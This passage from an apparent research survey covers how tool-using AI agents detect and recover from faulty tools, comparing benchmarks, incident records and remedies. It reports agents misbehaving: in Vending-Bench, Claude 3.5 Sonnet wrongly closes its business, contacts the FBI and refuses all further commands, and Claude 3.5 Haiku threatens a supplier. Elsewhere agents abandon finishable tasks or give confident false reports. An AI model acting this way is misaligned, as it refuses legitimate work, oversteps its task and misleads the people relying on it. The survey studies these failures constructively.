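| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 46.3% | 6.3% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 37.7% | 38.3% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The stronger models mostly used the substitute. When a model didn't, it was usually more likely to call an unrelated tool than to retry the broken one. GPT-4o called unrelated tools more often than it used the substitute. Such an agent may take a detour without ever repeating a call, so a harness that blocks identical calls wouldn't stop it.

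These retry rates are far below those in *Beyond Function Calling*, where retrying the same tool was the most common response to a first failed call, probably because Sun, Wang and colleagues always offered a ready substitute. They also treat replacement as the best response, though one retry is often worthwhile when a fault may be transient, so they would underrate a model that retries once and then switches.

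Because the benchmark stops after one action, it can't show how often a retry turns into a loop. If Gemini 2.5 Flash retried with the same 24.3% probability every time, it would retry three times in a row in only about 1.4% of cases. But that probability may change. In the very small models from an earlier section, a record of a failed call made the same call much more likely.

Another part of the benchmark removed a required tool and offered no substitute, so the right response was to refuse. GPT-5 refused in 75% of these cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 65%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 16% and Qwen3-VL-30B in 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually went on planning, although it reliably found another tool when there was one.

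In a run from *The Tool Decathlon*, an agent made the opposite mistake and stopped when it still had a way to finish the task. The user wanted DeepSeek-V3.1 to add licence information to some dataset pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The Hugging Face tools couldn't edit pages, but the user had pointed to a file with an access token, so the agent could have edited them with a few lines of code. Instead, it tried several times with the tools it had and with web searches. In its 28th turn, it correctly told the user which licence applied and ended the run without changing the pages.

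### How a simulated business ended with a call to the FBI

Most benchmark tasks take a few dozen calls at most, so a bad detour cannot last long. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) allows much longer detours because its agents run a simulated vending machine business for up to 2,000 messages. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It orders goods from suppliers by email and instructs a second agent to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. The model sees only the last 30,000 tokens of the history but can save notes.

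The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its shortest run, which covered about 18 simulated days, went badly wrong:

1. The agent ordered goods and believed that they had arrived before they had.
2. It told the second agent to fill the machine, which led to errors because the goods weren't there.
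3. It also believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales. The actual rule was ten days in a row without paying the fee.
4. It searched the web for an emergency contact and emailed an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure. No support team existed.
5. At message 245 of 1,076, it gave notice that it was closing the business.
6. The simulation kept charging the daily fee. The agent thought that it had closed the business, so it couldn't explain the charge and tried to contact the FBI.
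7. The harness kept reminding it to continue. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it eventually refused all commands because this was now "solely a law enforcement matter".

Nothing in this account suggests that a tool was faulty. The errors in step 2 and the charges in step 6 correctly reflected the state of the business, but the agent took both as signs that something outside its control had broken. The equivalent in the primes example is trusting its own expectation and blaming the interpreter.

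The agent could have found its mistake with a single call to check the stock in storage, or waited for the email that announces each delivery. There was little urgency, since $500 covers the fee for 250 days, though any money the agent had spent on goods would shorten that. More than three quarters of the run's messages came after the notice of closure.

All the models had runs that derailed, though not always in this way. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly accused a supplier of cheating it and sent increasingly extreme threats. o3-mini had periods when it just waited for the next day without ordering or restocking anything. An agent can therefore abandon its task without making unusual calls, and a search of the record for repeated errors would miss this.

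Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the agents' breakdowns and the point at which the context filled up and early messages began to drop out of view. This suggests that forgetting earlier actions was not the main cause, but it doesn't show what the cause was.

Each model had only five runs, too few to estimate precisely how often breakdowns happen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three runs and failed to in the other two, which is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

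Newer models may not break down like this. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, describes how *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a year and how its Arena version makes several agents compete. Talk slides published by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, list a different kind of problem in these simulations, in which agents formed price cartels. An agent has to keep track of its business and negotiate with others to fix prices, so it is hardly confused.

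Still, the breakdowns may not have gone away. A chart published with the slides includes only models that made a profit, so it would leave out an agent that spent the year writing to the FBI. Only full records of many runs would show whether current models never break down in this way or just do so rarely.

Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, has also moved the test into the real world. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Agents decide what to stock and what to charge, and can pay Andon Labs' staff to refill the machines. Unlike in the simulation, an agent's information about its stock can be wrong because a person made a mistake.

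### Eight weeks of incidents in one assistant

The most detailed record of a deployed agent comes from a personal assistant that has run on a single Mac since March 2026. It answers its owner on WhatsApp and Discord, and about 40 scheduled jobs collect information, summarise it and send out digests. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, who built the system and operates it, documented 22 incidents over eight weeks. In each, something had failed while every automatic check reported that all was well. Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

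| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer behaved differently from the test environment | 1 | A monitoring script crashed on an invalid character and stayed off for seven days |
| The code rested on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Some layer of the software swallowed the error or removed its cause | 5 | A report of an exhausted quota turned into a bare "502: Bad Gateway" |
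| Bad input turned into fluent false text | 4 | A stored error message became a news analysis |
| Somebody skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

(Wu also counts six smaller events under the first heading.)

The news analysis resulted from one malformed character. Every night, a job asks a language model to pick out interesting signals from about 290 notes, then asks a model to find patterns across them. One night, the character cut a request off partway, and the server rejected it with an HTTP 400 error. A logging function wrote the error to the same channel as the results, so the script saved the error text as a signal.

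So the second model call received a list of error messages and an instruction to find patterns in them. It wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest.

The HTTP 400 was an explicit fault when it occurred, but the script removed the context that marked the text as an error and presented it to the second model as data. An agent that handles error messages perfectly in a benchmark can still go wrong here, because whether a fault is explicit depends partly on the software between the tool and the model. Wu credits one small change, sending log messages to a separate channel, with breaking the chain.

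Software can also hide whether a fault is temporary. An evening digest failed two days running because earlier jobs had used up the day's free quota at the backup provider. The provider's response included this reason, but three layers of software each passed on less of it than they received. The final message was "502: Bad Gateway", which usually suggests a temporary server problem. Anyone relying on that message would have retried a call that couldn't work until the quota was renewed.

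In another incident, an old alert distracted the assistant from the user's question. The system had stored a warning from a monitoring program in the chat history, where it looked like one of the assistant's own messages. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture. The assistant replied that it had received a follow-up task about the alert and told the user to change a security setting on the Mac, a fix it had made up.

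An agent's own tool call can also cause trouble. After handling an alert, the assistant wrote "task complete" into a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which it mistook for a notepad. The harness reserved that file for control instructions, and any text in it made the model answer with a short code if nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code from outgoing messages. The user got no replies for 13 hours, although each component worked as designed.

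Wrong outputs misled a model in few of the 22 incidents. Wu classifies four as fluent false text, but one of those came mainly from an ordinary script that produced a plausible-looking weekly review after a model call failed. In another, the model read accurate information about research papers and wrongly inferred that the user's project had released new software. The other two, the invented crisis and the stray alert, are the clear cases of error text or an alert misleading a model.

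A person reading the assistant's output was the first to catch about 70% of the silent failures, typically because a digest looked thin or hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 automatic tests caught almost none of them. This is partly due to how Wu chose the incidents, since a fault that a test caught in time never became a silent failure. The 70% applies only to silent failures, and Wu notes that the operator may have been unusually attentive. The study also can't include failures that nobody has noticed yet.

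Wu and Claude, which helped build the system, classified the incidents themselves, and no independent person checked their decisions. Wu doesn't report how many times the jobs ran, so the 22 incidents can't be converted into a failure rate. The study covers one system with one main user, so it is best read as a set of well-documented examples of what can happen.

In the longest failure, which lasted 60 days, backups to an external drive kept failing with a permission error. Debugging took a detour of several weeks as Wu and Claude tested and ruled out six explanations, including the drive's format, file ownership and a loose connection. The cause was a security rule in the operating system that blocked scheduled programs from accessing the drive.

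The same rule was blocking several of the diagnostic tools. They returned nothing, which the system recorded as "normal/empty", so each blocked check seemed to rule out a problem it had never examined. These checks failed for the same reason as the thing they were checking, unlike the second program in the primes example. The answer came from the operating system's log, which the rule didn't affect.

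This kind of detour is hard to recognise while it is happening, because each check was reasonable and the debugging was careful. Wu also describes less careful debugging, in which Claude, without strict rules, tended to match a symptom to a plausible fix very quickly. One series of incidents consisted of five successive fixes to a problem that needed only copying a single file. Wu then required a full explanation of the cause before anyone, human or AI, changed the code.

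## Tests of remedies: prompts, output checks and training with faults

A remedy that works is also evidence about why agents fail. If a warning in the prompt is enough, the agent could already handle the fault but wasn't looking for it. If the agent also needs a list of other tools, it probably didn't know what to do next. If neither helps, the agent may need training.

An agent must notice a fault and then find a way around it to recover, so a remedy that improves one step as intended can still look useless if the agent usually fails at the other. For example, an agent that notices 50% of faults and recovers from 20% of those it notices (invented figures) recovers from 10% overall. Noticing 90% of faults would raise that only to 18%, while recovering from 80% of the faults it already notices would raise it to 40%.

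### Prompts that warn about faulty tools

Sun and colleagues tried the simplest remedy with their faulty calculator. They added a disclaimer to the prompt, warning the model that the tool sometimes gives incorrect answers and asking it to verify the output. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 23% to 53%, Command-R+'s from 57% to 76% and GPT-4's from 76% to 82%, while Command-R's fell from 16% to 14%. When the models also reasoned step by step, the disclaimer improved the accuracy of all five, and GPT-3.5's rose from 46% to 81%.

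Kraishan got no such improvement from a similar request, a single added line asking the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models treated silent faults as a problem in 60.6% of trials without the line and 59.6% with it. Recovery, repeated calls and false alarms also hardly changed.

The failure-aware prompt that Zhu and colleagues wrote for ToolMaze is longer. It warns that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and asks the agent to consider whether the fields are present, the values make sense and the types fit the next step. It also mentions that other combinations of tools may do the job, and tells the agent to stop and report the failed step if nothing works. These are success rates with the standard prompt and then with this one:

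| Model | Explicit transient | Explicit permanent | Silent transient | Silent permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.8% → 65.3% | 30.0% → 42.5% | 6.8% → 43.3% | 9.0% → 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% → 75.5% | 27.0% → 39.5% | 5.8% → 27.8% | 6.0% → 25.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.3% → 48.8% | 18.8% → 24.0% | 3.3% → 9.5% | 2.3% → 6.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 36.5% → 44.3% | 22.8% → 25.3% | 9.5% → 9.3% | 7.3% → 9.0% |

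The same prompt wording raised Gemini's success with silent transient faults more than sixfold but left MiniMax's unchanged.

Kraishan suggests that a general instruction to check loses its force when the agent is in the middle of a plan, whereas Sun and colleagues' models had a single output to judge. That is plausible, but ToolMaze's agents were also in the middle of long tasks. The prompts differ in other ways that could matter:

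| Added text | Describes what a bad output looks like | Mentions a way to recover | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, Sun and colleagues | No | No, but the model can do the sum itself | One sum |
| Line about checking, Kraishan | No | No | Several requests in a row |
| Failure-aware prompt, Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in general terms | A chain of five or more calls |

Telling models what bad outputs look like seems to help them notice faults. In their household robot experiment, Sun and colleagues compared the disclaimer with a checklist of the ways an action can fail. The disclaimer changed the models' F1 scores on the action planner by between −2 and +6 points, and the checklist by between +1 and +14. ToolMaze's prompt resembles the checklist, and the benchmark's silent faults were of the kinds that prompt describes, such as missing fields and impossible values. Kraishan's tests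 included some wrong values that no check could have caught, so even a better prompt might have had less effect there.

ToolMaze's results with explicit faults offer some support for the idea that a prompt naming a way to recover helps more than one asking for vigilance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success with explicit transient faults rose by 26.5 points under such a prompt. A reminder to inspect outputs adds little when the fault is a visible 503 error, so the gain presumably came from changing how the model responded to errors it had already seen.

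The evidence is indirect, though. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the parts of their prompt separately, and some of the gain with permanent faults probably comes from the instruction to stop, which is the only way to succeed at level 1. Missing recovery advice also can't explain Kraishan's result, because the agents there didn't notice more faults. Agents may well need both a description of what to look for and advice on what to do about it.

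Warnings can also make an agent reject good outputs. When Sun and colleagues' models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, warnings made the smaller ones reject far too many correct results. Zhu and colleagues describe using the failure-aware prompt only in runs with faults, so their results don't show how it would affect performance in runs without them.

### Notices that list other tools

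*Outcome Monitors* tests the recovery idea more directly. A program, not the model, looks for wrong outputs, and the agent decides what to do about them. It works as follows:

1. The program reads the tool outputs from runs without faults. For ToolMaze it used 400 tasks, and learned the rules for each task only from other tasks.
2. It looks for properties that held in every example and keeps those with enough examples behind them.
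3. During a new run, it checks each output against the rules for that tool.
4. If an output breaks a rule, the agent receives the unchanged output along with a notice, which it may ignore.

Some rules check a single field. If a field such as a price was numeric in at least three examples and always positive, it must stay positive. Other rules relate two values. For example, the output must repeat the flight number the agent asked about, and two fields that have always had a linear relationship must keep it. Such a relationship can be a coincidence. One learned rule tied a shopping cart's subtotal to the number of items, which would fail for any cart with differently priced goods.

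One weather tool had always returned the temperature as a whole number. If $y$ is the tool's output, the rule is

$$\text{type}(y[\text{celsius\_now}]) = \text{integer}$$

When a faulty output contained text in that field, the program attached a notice with this content:

| Part of the notice | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | inconsistent |
| Tool | `get_weatherapi_alert_card_native` |
| Problem | unexpected type in `celsius_now` |
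| Expected | integer |
| Received | string |
| Tools to try | the same tool again, or `get_visualcrossing_forecast_chip_native` |

The researchers tested the notices on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks (levels 3 and 4), all with silent faults. Two DeepSeek and two Qwen models completed 35 of 320 runs without the notices (10.9%) and 90 with them (28.1%), and each of the four improved. In a separate test, MiniMax M3 improved from 5 of 80 tasks to 20. After a notice, agents switched to a listed substitute 48.6% of the time, called some other tool 33.5% and retried 14.0%.

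Both conditions already used ToolMaze's failure-aware prompt, so the notices helped beyond what a general warning did. Access to more reasoning didn't make up for missing notices. Without notices, the two DeepSeek models completed 27 of 160 runs whether or not they could use 8,192 thinking tokens. With notices, they completed 50 without thinking and 55 with it.

To find out which part of the notice mattered, the researchers ran a separate test on 57 other tasks with the two DeepSeek models. They attached a general warning to every output, right or wrong, and included the list of tools in only one version:

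| Condition | V4 Flash | V4 Pro | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 17 of 57 | 12 of 57 | 25% |
| Warning without the tool list | 14 of 57 | 16 of 57 | 26% |
| Warning with the tool list | 19 of 57 | 24 of 57 | 38% |

The gain disappeared without the list. This is the best evidence that telling an agent what it can do next helps more than telling it to be careful, though most of the effect comes from V4 Pro. Replacing the description of the problem with a general caution made no detectable difference, but with so few tasks, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more.

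The list also gave the agents information they didn't otherwise have, since none of ToolMaze's 270 tool descriptions names a substitute. An agent that knew from the start which tools were interchangeable might need the notices less. In a related test on the same tasks, agents completed 46 of 114 runs when the list came with every output, 33 when it came only after a detected violation, and 26 without any notice. Constant notices did better than notices after violations partly because the program missed some faults. But constant notices are a nuisance, with about 600 per model compared with fewer than 100.

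### Where the output checks stop working

Learned rules can catch only the kinds of faults they describe. In an audit on ToolMaze's own silent faults, the program caught 79.6% and raised a false alarm on 1.39% of clean outputs. Someone who hadn't seen the rules then wrote new faults based on the incidents that Wu documented in a personal assistant, and the program caught about 46% of those. For one of the models, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers and statuses, but only 6 of 27 in otherwise plausible text.

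The notices didn't raise the completion rate on these faults, but agents completed about two thirds of the tasks even without notices, so there was less to gain. The completion rate also didn't reflect some of the damage. The researchers could trace the corrupted value in 122 of the runs without notices. It reached a later call or the final answer in 27 of those runs, and 17 of the 27 still counted as successes.

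In a second environment, retail tasks from τ-bench, the notices again helped more when the fault was more harmful. When an order had an impossible status, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 6 of 50 tasks without the notices and 20 with them. When an order's totals didn't add up, it completed 35 of 50 with or without them. The researchers chose both faults to be detectable by their rules, so this tests how useful the notices are, not how well the program detects faults in general.

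On 114 ToolMaze runs without faults, the notices rescued five and spoiled five. A false alarm can therefore do harm even though the agent is free to ignore it. Whether the notices are worth using depends on how common faults are. Taking the pessimistic end of each 95% interval, they raise success by 11.25 points when there is a fault and lower it by 5.26 points when there isn't. If a share $\pi$ of tasks contains a fault, the notices help on balance when

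$$11.25\,\pi > 5.26\,(1-\pi)$$

which means that $\pi$ must be above about 32%. On the central estimates they cost nothing on clean tasks and help at any rate of faults, so a developer would want to measure the effect on ordinary runs before relying on them.

A second language model could check the agent's work instead. The researchers compared the notices with a reviewer that criticised each tool call before it ran. On 160 runs, the agents completed 29 alone, 35 with the reviewer and 53 with notices. The reviewer raised the cost sixfold, and the notices raised it by 7%. But the reviewer saw only the calls, so the comparison is little evidence about how well a model that reviews outputs would work.

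### Retry limits and loop detection

Notices leave every choice to the agent, but a harness can also enforce limits. With a retry limit, the harness refuses a call once the agent's attempts at it have failed a set number of times. The refusal message can also list other tools, which is the most useful part of the notices.

The right retry limit depends on how the tool fails. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added faults to existing benchmarks. By default, a call to a working tool returned a proper output 60% of the time, and a tool never failed more than twice in a row. The chance of a proper output was therefore 60% on the first attempt, $1 - 0.4^2 = 84\%$ within two, and 100% within three. A limit of one retry would give up on 16% of calls to working tools, all of which a second retry would fix. But the benchmark also blocked some tools for the whole task, and retrying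 those was useless. If the error is the same in both cases, the harness can't distinguish them, so any fixed limit is a compromise.

Limiting the total number of calls is a cruder remedy. Kraishan's agents reached their 15-call limit in many fault-free trials, so a lower limit meant to stop detours would also have cut off ordinary work.

Loop detection compares recent calls and intervenes when they repeat. In Kraishan's trials, a detector that waited for three identical calls in a row would have reacted to fewer than 2% of the faults, whereas one that ignored the arguments would have reacted to as many as 22%. Many of the extra alarms would have interrupted sensible attempts with corrected arguments. Comparing the outputs too might work better, because an identical call that returns an identical error gives the agent no new information. The harness would still need an exception for calls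 that check whether a slow job has finished.

Loops are probably a bigger problem for small models. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, observe that small models often repeat an invalid call after an error instead of reading the message. Training can also create loops. When Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model without a constraint keeping it close to its starting point, its repetition rate passed 80% within 30 updates. They used the constraint and also gave zero reward to any run with four or more identical calls.

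### Should failed attempts stay in the context?

Researchers disagree about whether harnesses should remove failed attempts from the history. The argument for removal is that models tend to copy what is in their context, and old errors take up space there. CLEANER, the training method that replaces failed programs with corrected ones, follows this reasoning. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues instead keep each failed call in the context with an error message, so that the model can practise responding to errors.

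Their gains from training don't settle the question, because they didn't compare visible errors with hidden ones. CLEANER came closer to a fair comparison by switching off the editing at test time, which changed the scores only slightly. Hiding failed programs from a trained model therefore seems to make little difference when a correct program replaces them.

Hiding a failure is riskier when no working call replaces it, as with Gumaan's very small models, or when the failure's effects persist outside the conversation, as in the experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues. In that experiment, a truthful note about the mistake worked best.

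These results favour replacing a failed attempt with a short factual note on what the agent tried, what went wrong and what the attempt changed. This removes most of the text a model might copy but keeps the information it needs. Deleting the attempt entirely is safest when the corrected version makes it irrelevant, as with a misspelt variable in a maths program. A note may not remove all the harm, though, since the models Cheng and colleagues tested still did worse with a failed draft after being told it was wrong.

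### Practising recovery from errors

If agents fail because they have rarely seen tools fail, training with faults should help. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, started from recorded runs on ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use tasks. They cut each run off at the point where an error occurred and had GPT-5 write a continuation that recovers from it, which produced more than 50,000 training runs. They then trained four open models to imitate these runs, with the loss

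$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

The first term covers the whole run and the second covers only the recovery steps, so the text of a recovery step in effect counts $1 + \lambda$ times as much as other text.

PALADIN also has a second part, which works while the agent is running. When a tool fails, the system looks up the most similar of about 55 example failures and applies the recovery action stored with it. Removing this lookup shows how much the models had learned from training:

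| Model | Untrained | Training only | Training and lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

These figures are the shares of faults from which the agent recovered. Training alone accounts for roughly half to two thirds of the total gain, and instructions given to the agent at the right moment account for the rest, which is consistent with the results on tool lists.

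The absolute figures warrant some caution because GPT-5 wrote the recoveries in the training data, simulated the tools in the test and graded the results using guidelines on what a good recovery looks like. A model trained to recover in GPT-5's style might score well partly for that reason.

Imitation has another drawback, which Fission-GRPO addresses. As a model improves, it makes different mistakes from those in a fixed collection. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore let the model practise on its own latest errors:

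1. The model makes eight attempts at a task and learns from them with ordinary GRPO.
2. For each failed attempt, a program or a second model writes an error message. The second model sees the correct call but must not reveal it.
3. The failed call and the message go into the context, and the model makes several new attempts from there.
4. The model learns from these attempts by comparing them with one another.

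The extra attempts matter because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Suppose that a model solves a task 5% of the time. All eight attempts then fail with probability $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$, and the group teaches it nothing. If the error message raises its chance to 40%, eight new attempts all fail only $0.6^8 \approx 2\%$ of the time. (These figures are invented.)

With this method, Qwen3-8B's recovery rate on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard rose by 5.7 points and its overall accuracy rose from 42.75% to 46.75%. The gain is smaller than PALADIN's, but the test is more natural because the errors came from the model's own calls. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to correct its bad calls, but it doesn't show that the model can cope with a broken tool. The method also gives the model more attempts to learn from, which could explain part of the improvement.

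### Mixing faults into ordinary training

Another approach is to let tools fail during normal reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on simulated tasks, with 64 attempts per task. In up to half of the attempts, a language model altered the user's messages or the tools' outputs. The altered outputs could contain errors, gaps, false information or useless details. Training began without this noise, and the researchers added more whenever the model's success with noise came within five points of its success without it.

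They also calculated advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. If 80% of clean attempts and 40% of noisy ones succeeded, with equal numbers of each, pooling them would give every success an advantage of +0.82. With separate groups, a clean success gets +0.50 and a noisy success gets +1.22, so the model learns more from a success in the group where successes are rarer.

They tested the models on AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues' noisy versions of everyday tasks. Training with noise raised average success across six types of task by 3.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 4.7 points for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with the same training without noise. The training included noise from users as well as tools, so these gains don't come from practice with faulty tools alone.

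Training worked best when only some attempts contained noise. On delivery tasks with noise, the smaller model scored 11.75% before training, 16.0% after training without noise, 21.5% with the full method and 13.25% when every training attempt contained noise. The researchers didn't examine why constant noise helped so little, but a model that hardly ever succeeds has little to learn from, and constant faults may also teach it that tools are worthless.

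Chen, Nguyen and colleagues controlled what each training task required. In some tasks, retrying the original tool could work. In others, the agent had to switch to an equivalent tool, and in the rest it had no way to complete the task. The researchers also gave the agent written advice, including a map of equivalent tools, rules for retrying and giving up, and recovery rates estimated from earlier runs for each fault in each tool. With a uniform prior, three recoveries in eight runs would give an estimated rate of $(3+1)/(8+2) = 40\%$.

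They tested the advice and the training on 402 retail tasks that the models hadn't seen in training:

| Condition | Qwen3-4B, no faults | Qwen3-4B, faults | Qwen3-8B, no faults | Qwen3-8B, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.3% | 20.1% | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| Advice only | 65.3% | 36.9% | 57.2% | 39.3% |
| Training only | 64.5% | 26.4% | 56.8% | 37.4% |
| Both | 63.9% | 40.8% | 59.4% | 41.4% |

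For both models, the written advice helped more than the training. Most of its benefit came from the map and the rules, which raised the smaller model's success on the full set of tasks from 23.2% to 33.7%. The estimates alone raised it only to 24.9%. The researchers didn't test the map and the rules separately, but the result fits the other evidence that agents benefit from knowing their options.

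For the advice figures in the table, the researchers updated the estimates after each task according to whether the benchmark judged the agent successful. A deployed agent may not have this feedback. With fixed estimates, the full advice still brought the smaller model to 37.8% on the full set of tasks, compared with 41.6% with updates, so most of the gain remains without the feedback.

Advice did little to help when tools returned wrong content. It raised the smaller model's success by 18 to 25 points in tasks with timeouts, rate limits, server errors or malformed responses, but by only 2.7 points with outdated values. With factual errors, success fell by 4.6 points. With the same advice, the trained model's success on factual errors was 10.5 points higher than with advice alone. A map of other tools is useful only once the agent knows it needs a different tool. Training may help the agent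 notice this, but the researchers didn't measure whether it did.

### New faults and ordinary tasks

A method that works only on the faults it trained with would be of limited use, because deployed tools fail in ways that nobody anticipated. The four training studies test this less well than their headline results suggest:

| Method | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PALADIN | Errors outside its list of examples | Recovery of 80–96%, but the figures are doubtful |
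| Fission-GRPO | Two benchmarks with different tools | Best results in most settings |
| *Learning to Act under Noise* | The tasks, but not the kinds of noise | 3.8 to 4.7 points better than training without noise |
| Bench2Robust | Airline and function-calling tasks, with the same kinds of fault | 2.7 and 1.5 points better than the untrained model |

Only PALADIN claims to test unfamiliar kinds of error. Vuddanti and colleagues report that it keeps 95.2% of its recovery performance on unseen tools. But for all four models, the recovery rates they give for unseen errors match those in their main results to the first decimal. Two different tests are unlikely to produce the same figures, and a match would mean that PALADIN kept 100% of its performance, not 95.2%, so it's unclear how it performed on new errors.

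The noise in *Learning to Act under Noise* falls into the same categories as the noise in its test, and the two studies share several researchers. The gains show that the model can handle familiar problems in new tasks, which is useful but doesn't establish general robustness. In Bench2Robust, training on retail tasks helped only slightly in other domains, and any effect on telecom tasks was within the margin of error. Advice written for the new domain raised the gains to 9.0 points on airline tasks and 5.0 on function calling. To recover from faults, an agent seems to need much knowledge that is specific to the domain, about which tools can replace which.

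Training with faults doesn't seem to reduce success on ordinary tasks. In noise-free tests, the models trained with noise in *Learning to Act under Noise* scored 1.3 and 1.8 points higher than models trained without it. In Bench2Robust, training alone changed scores by +0.2 points for the smaller model and −1.5 for the larger, too little to mean much with one training run each. Vuddanti and colleagues don't report separate results for the tasks with and without errors in their main test.

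These remedies can make an agent do more work. PALADIN's efficiency score is one divided by the average number of steps, so Gemma's fall from 0.476 to 0.312 means it went from about 2.1 steps per task to 3.2, but Qwen needed slightly fewer steps than before. In Chen, Cai and colleagues' retail tests with noise, the smaller model made fewer tool calls than one trained without noise, 11.4 compared with 13.7, but wrote longer replies. Its reasoning and replies together used about 24% more tokens even in tests without noise, so users would pay for extra tokens even when all the tools work.

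This evidence doesn't show that training teaches an agent when to give up. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues included impossible tasks in training, but their reward gave no credit for stopping correctly, and they left such tasks out of the test because the benchmark couldn't score them. They warn that training for persistence could lead an agent to retry calls to real services too often.
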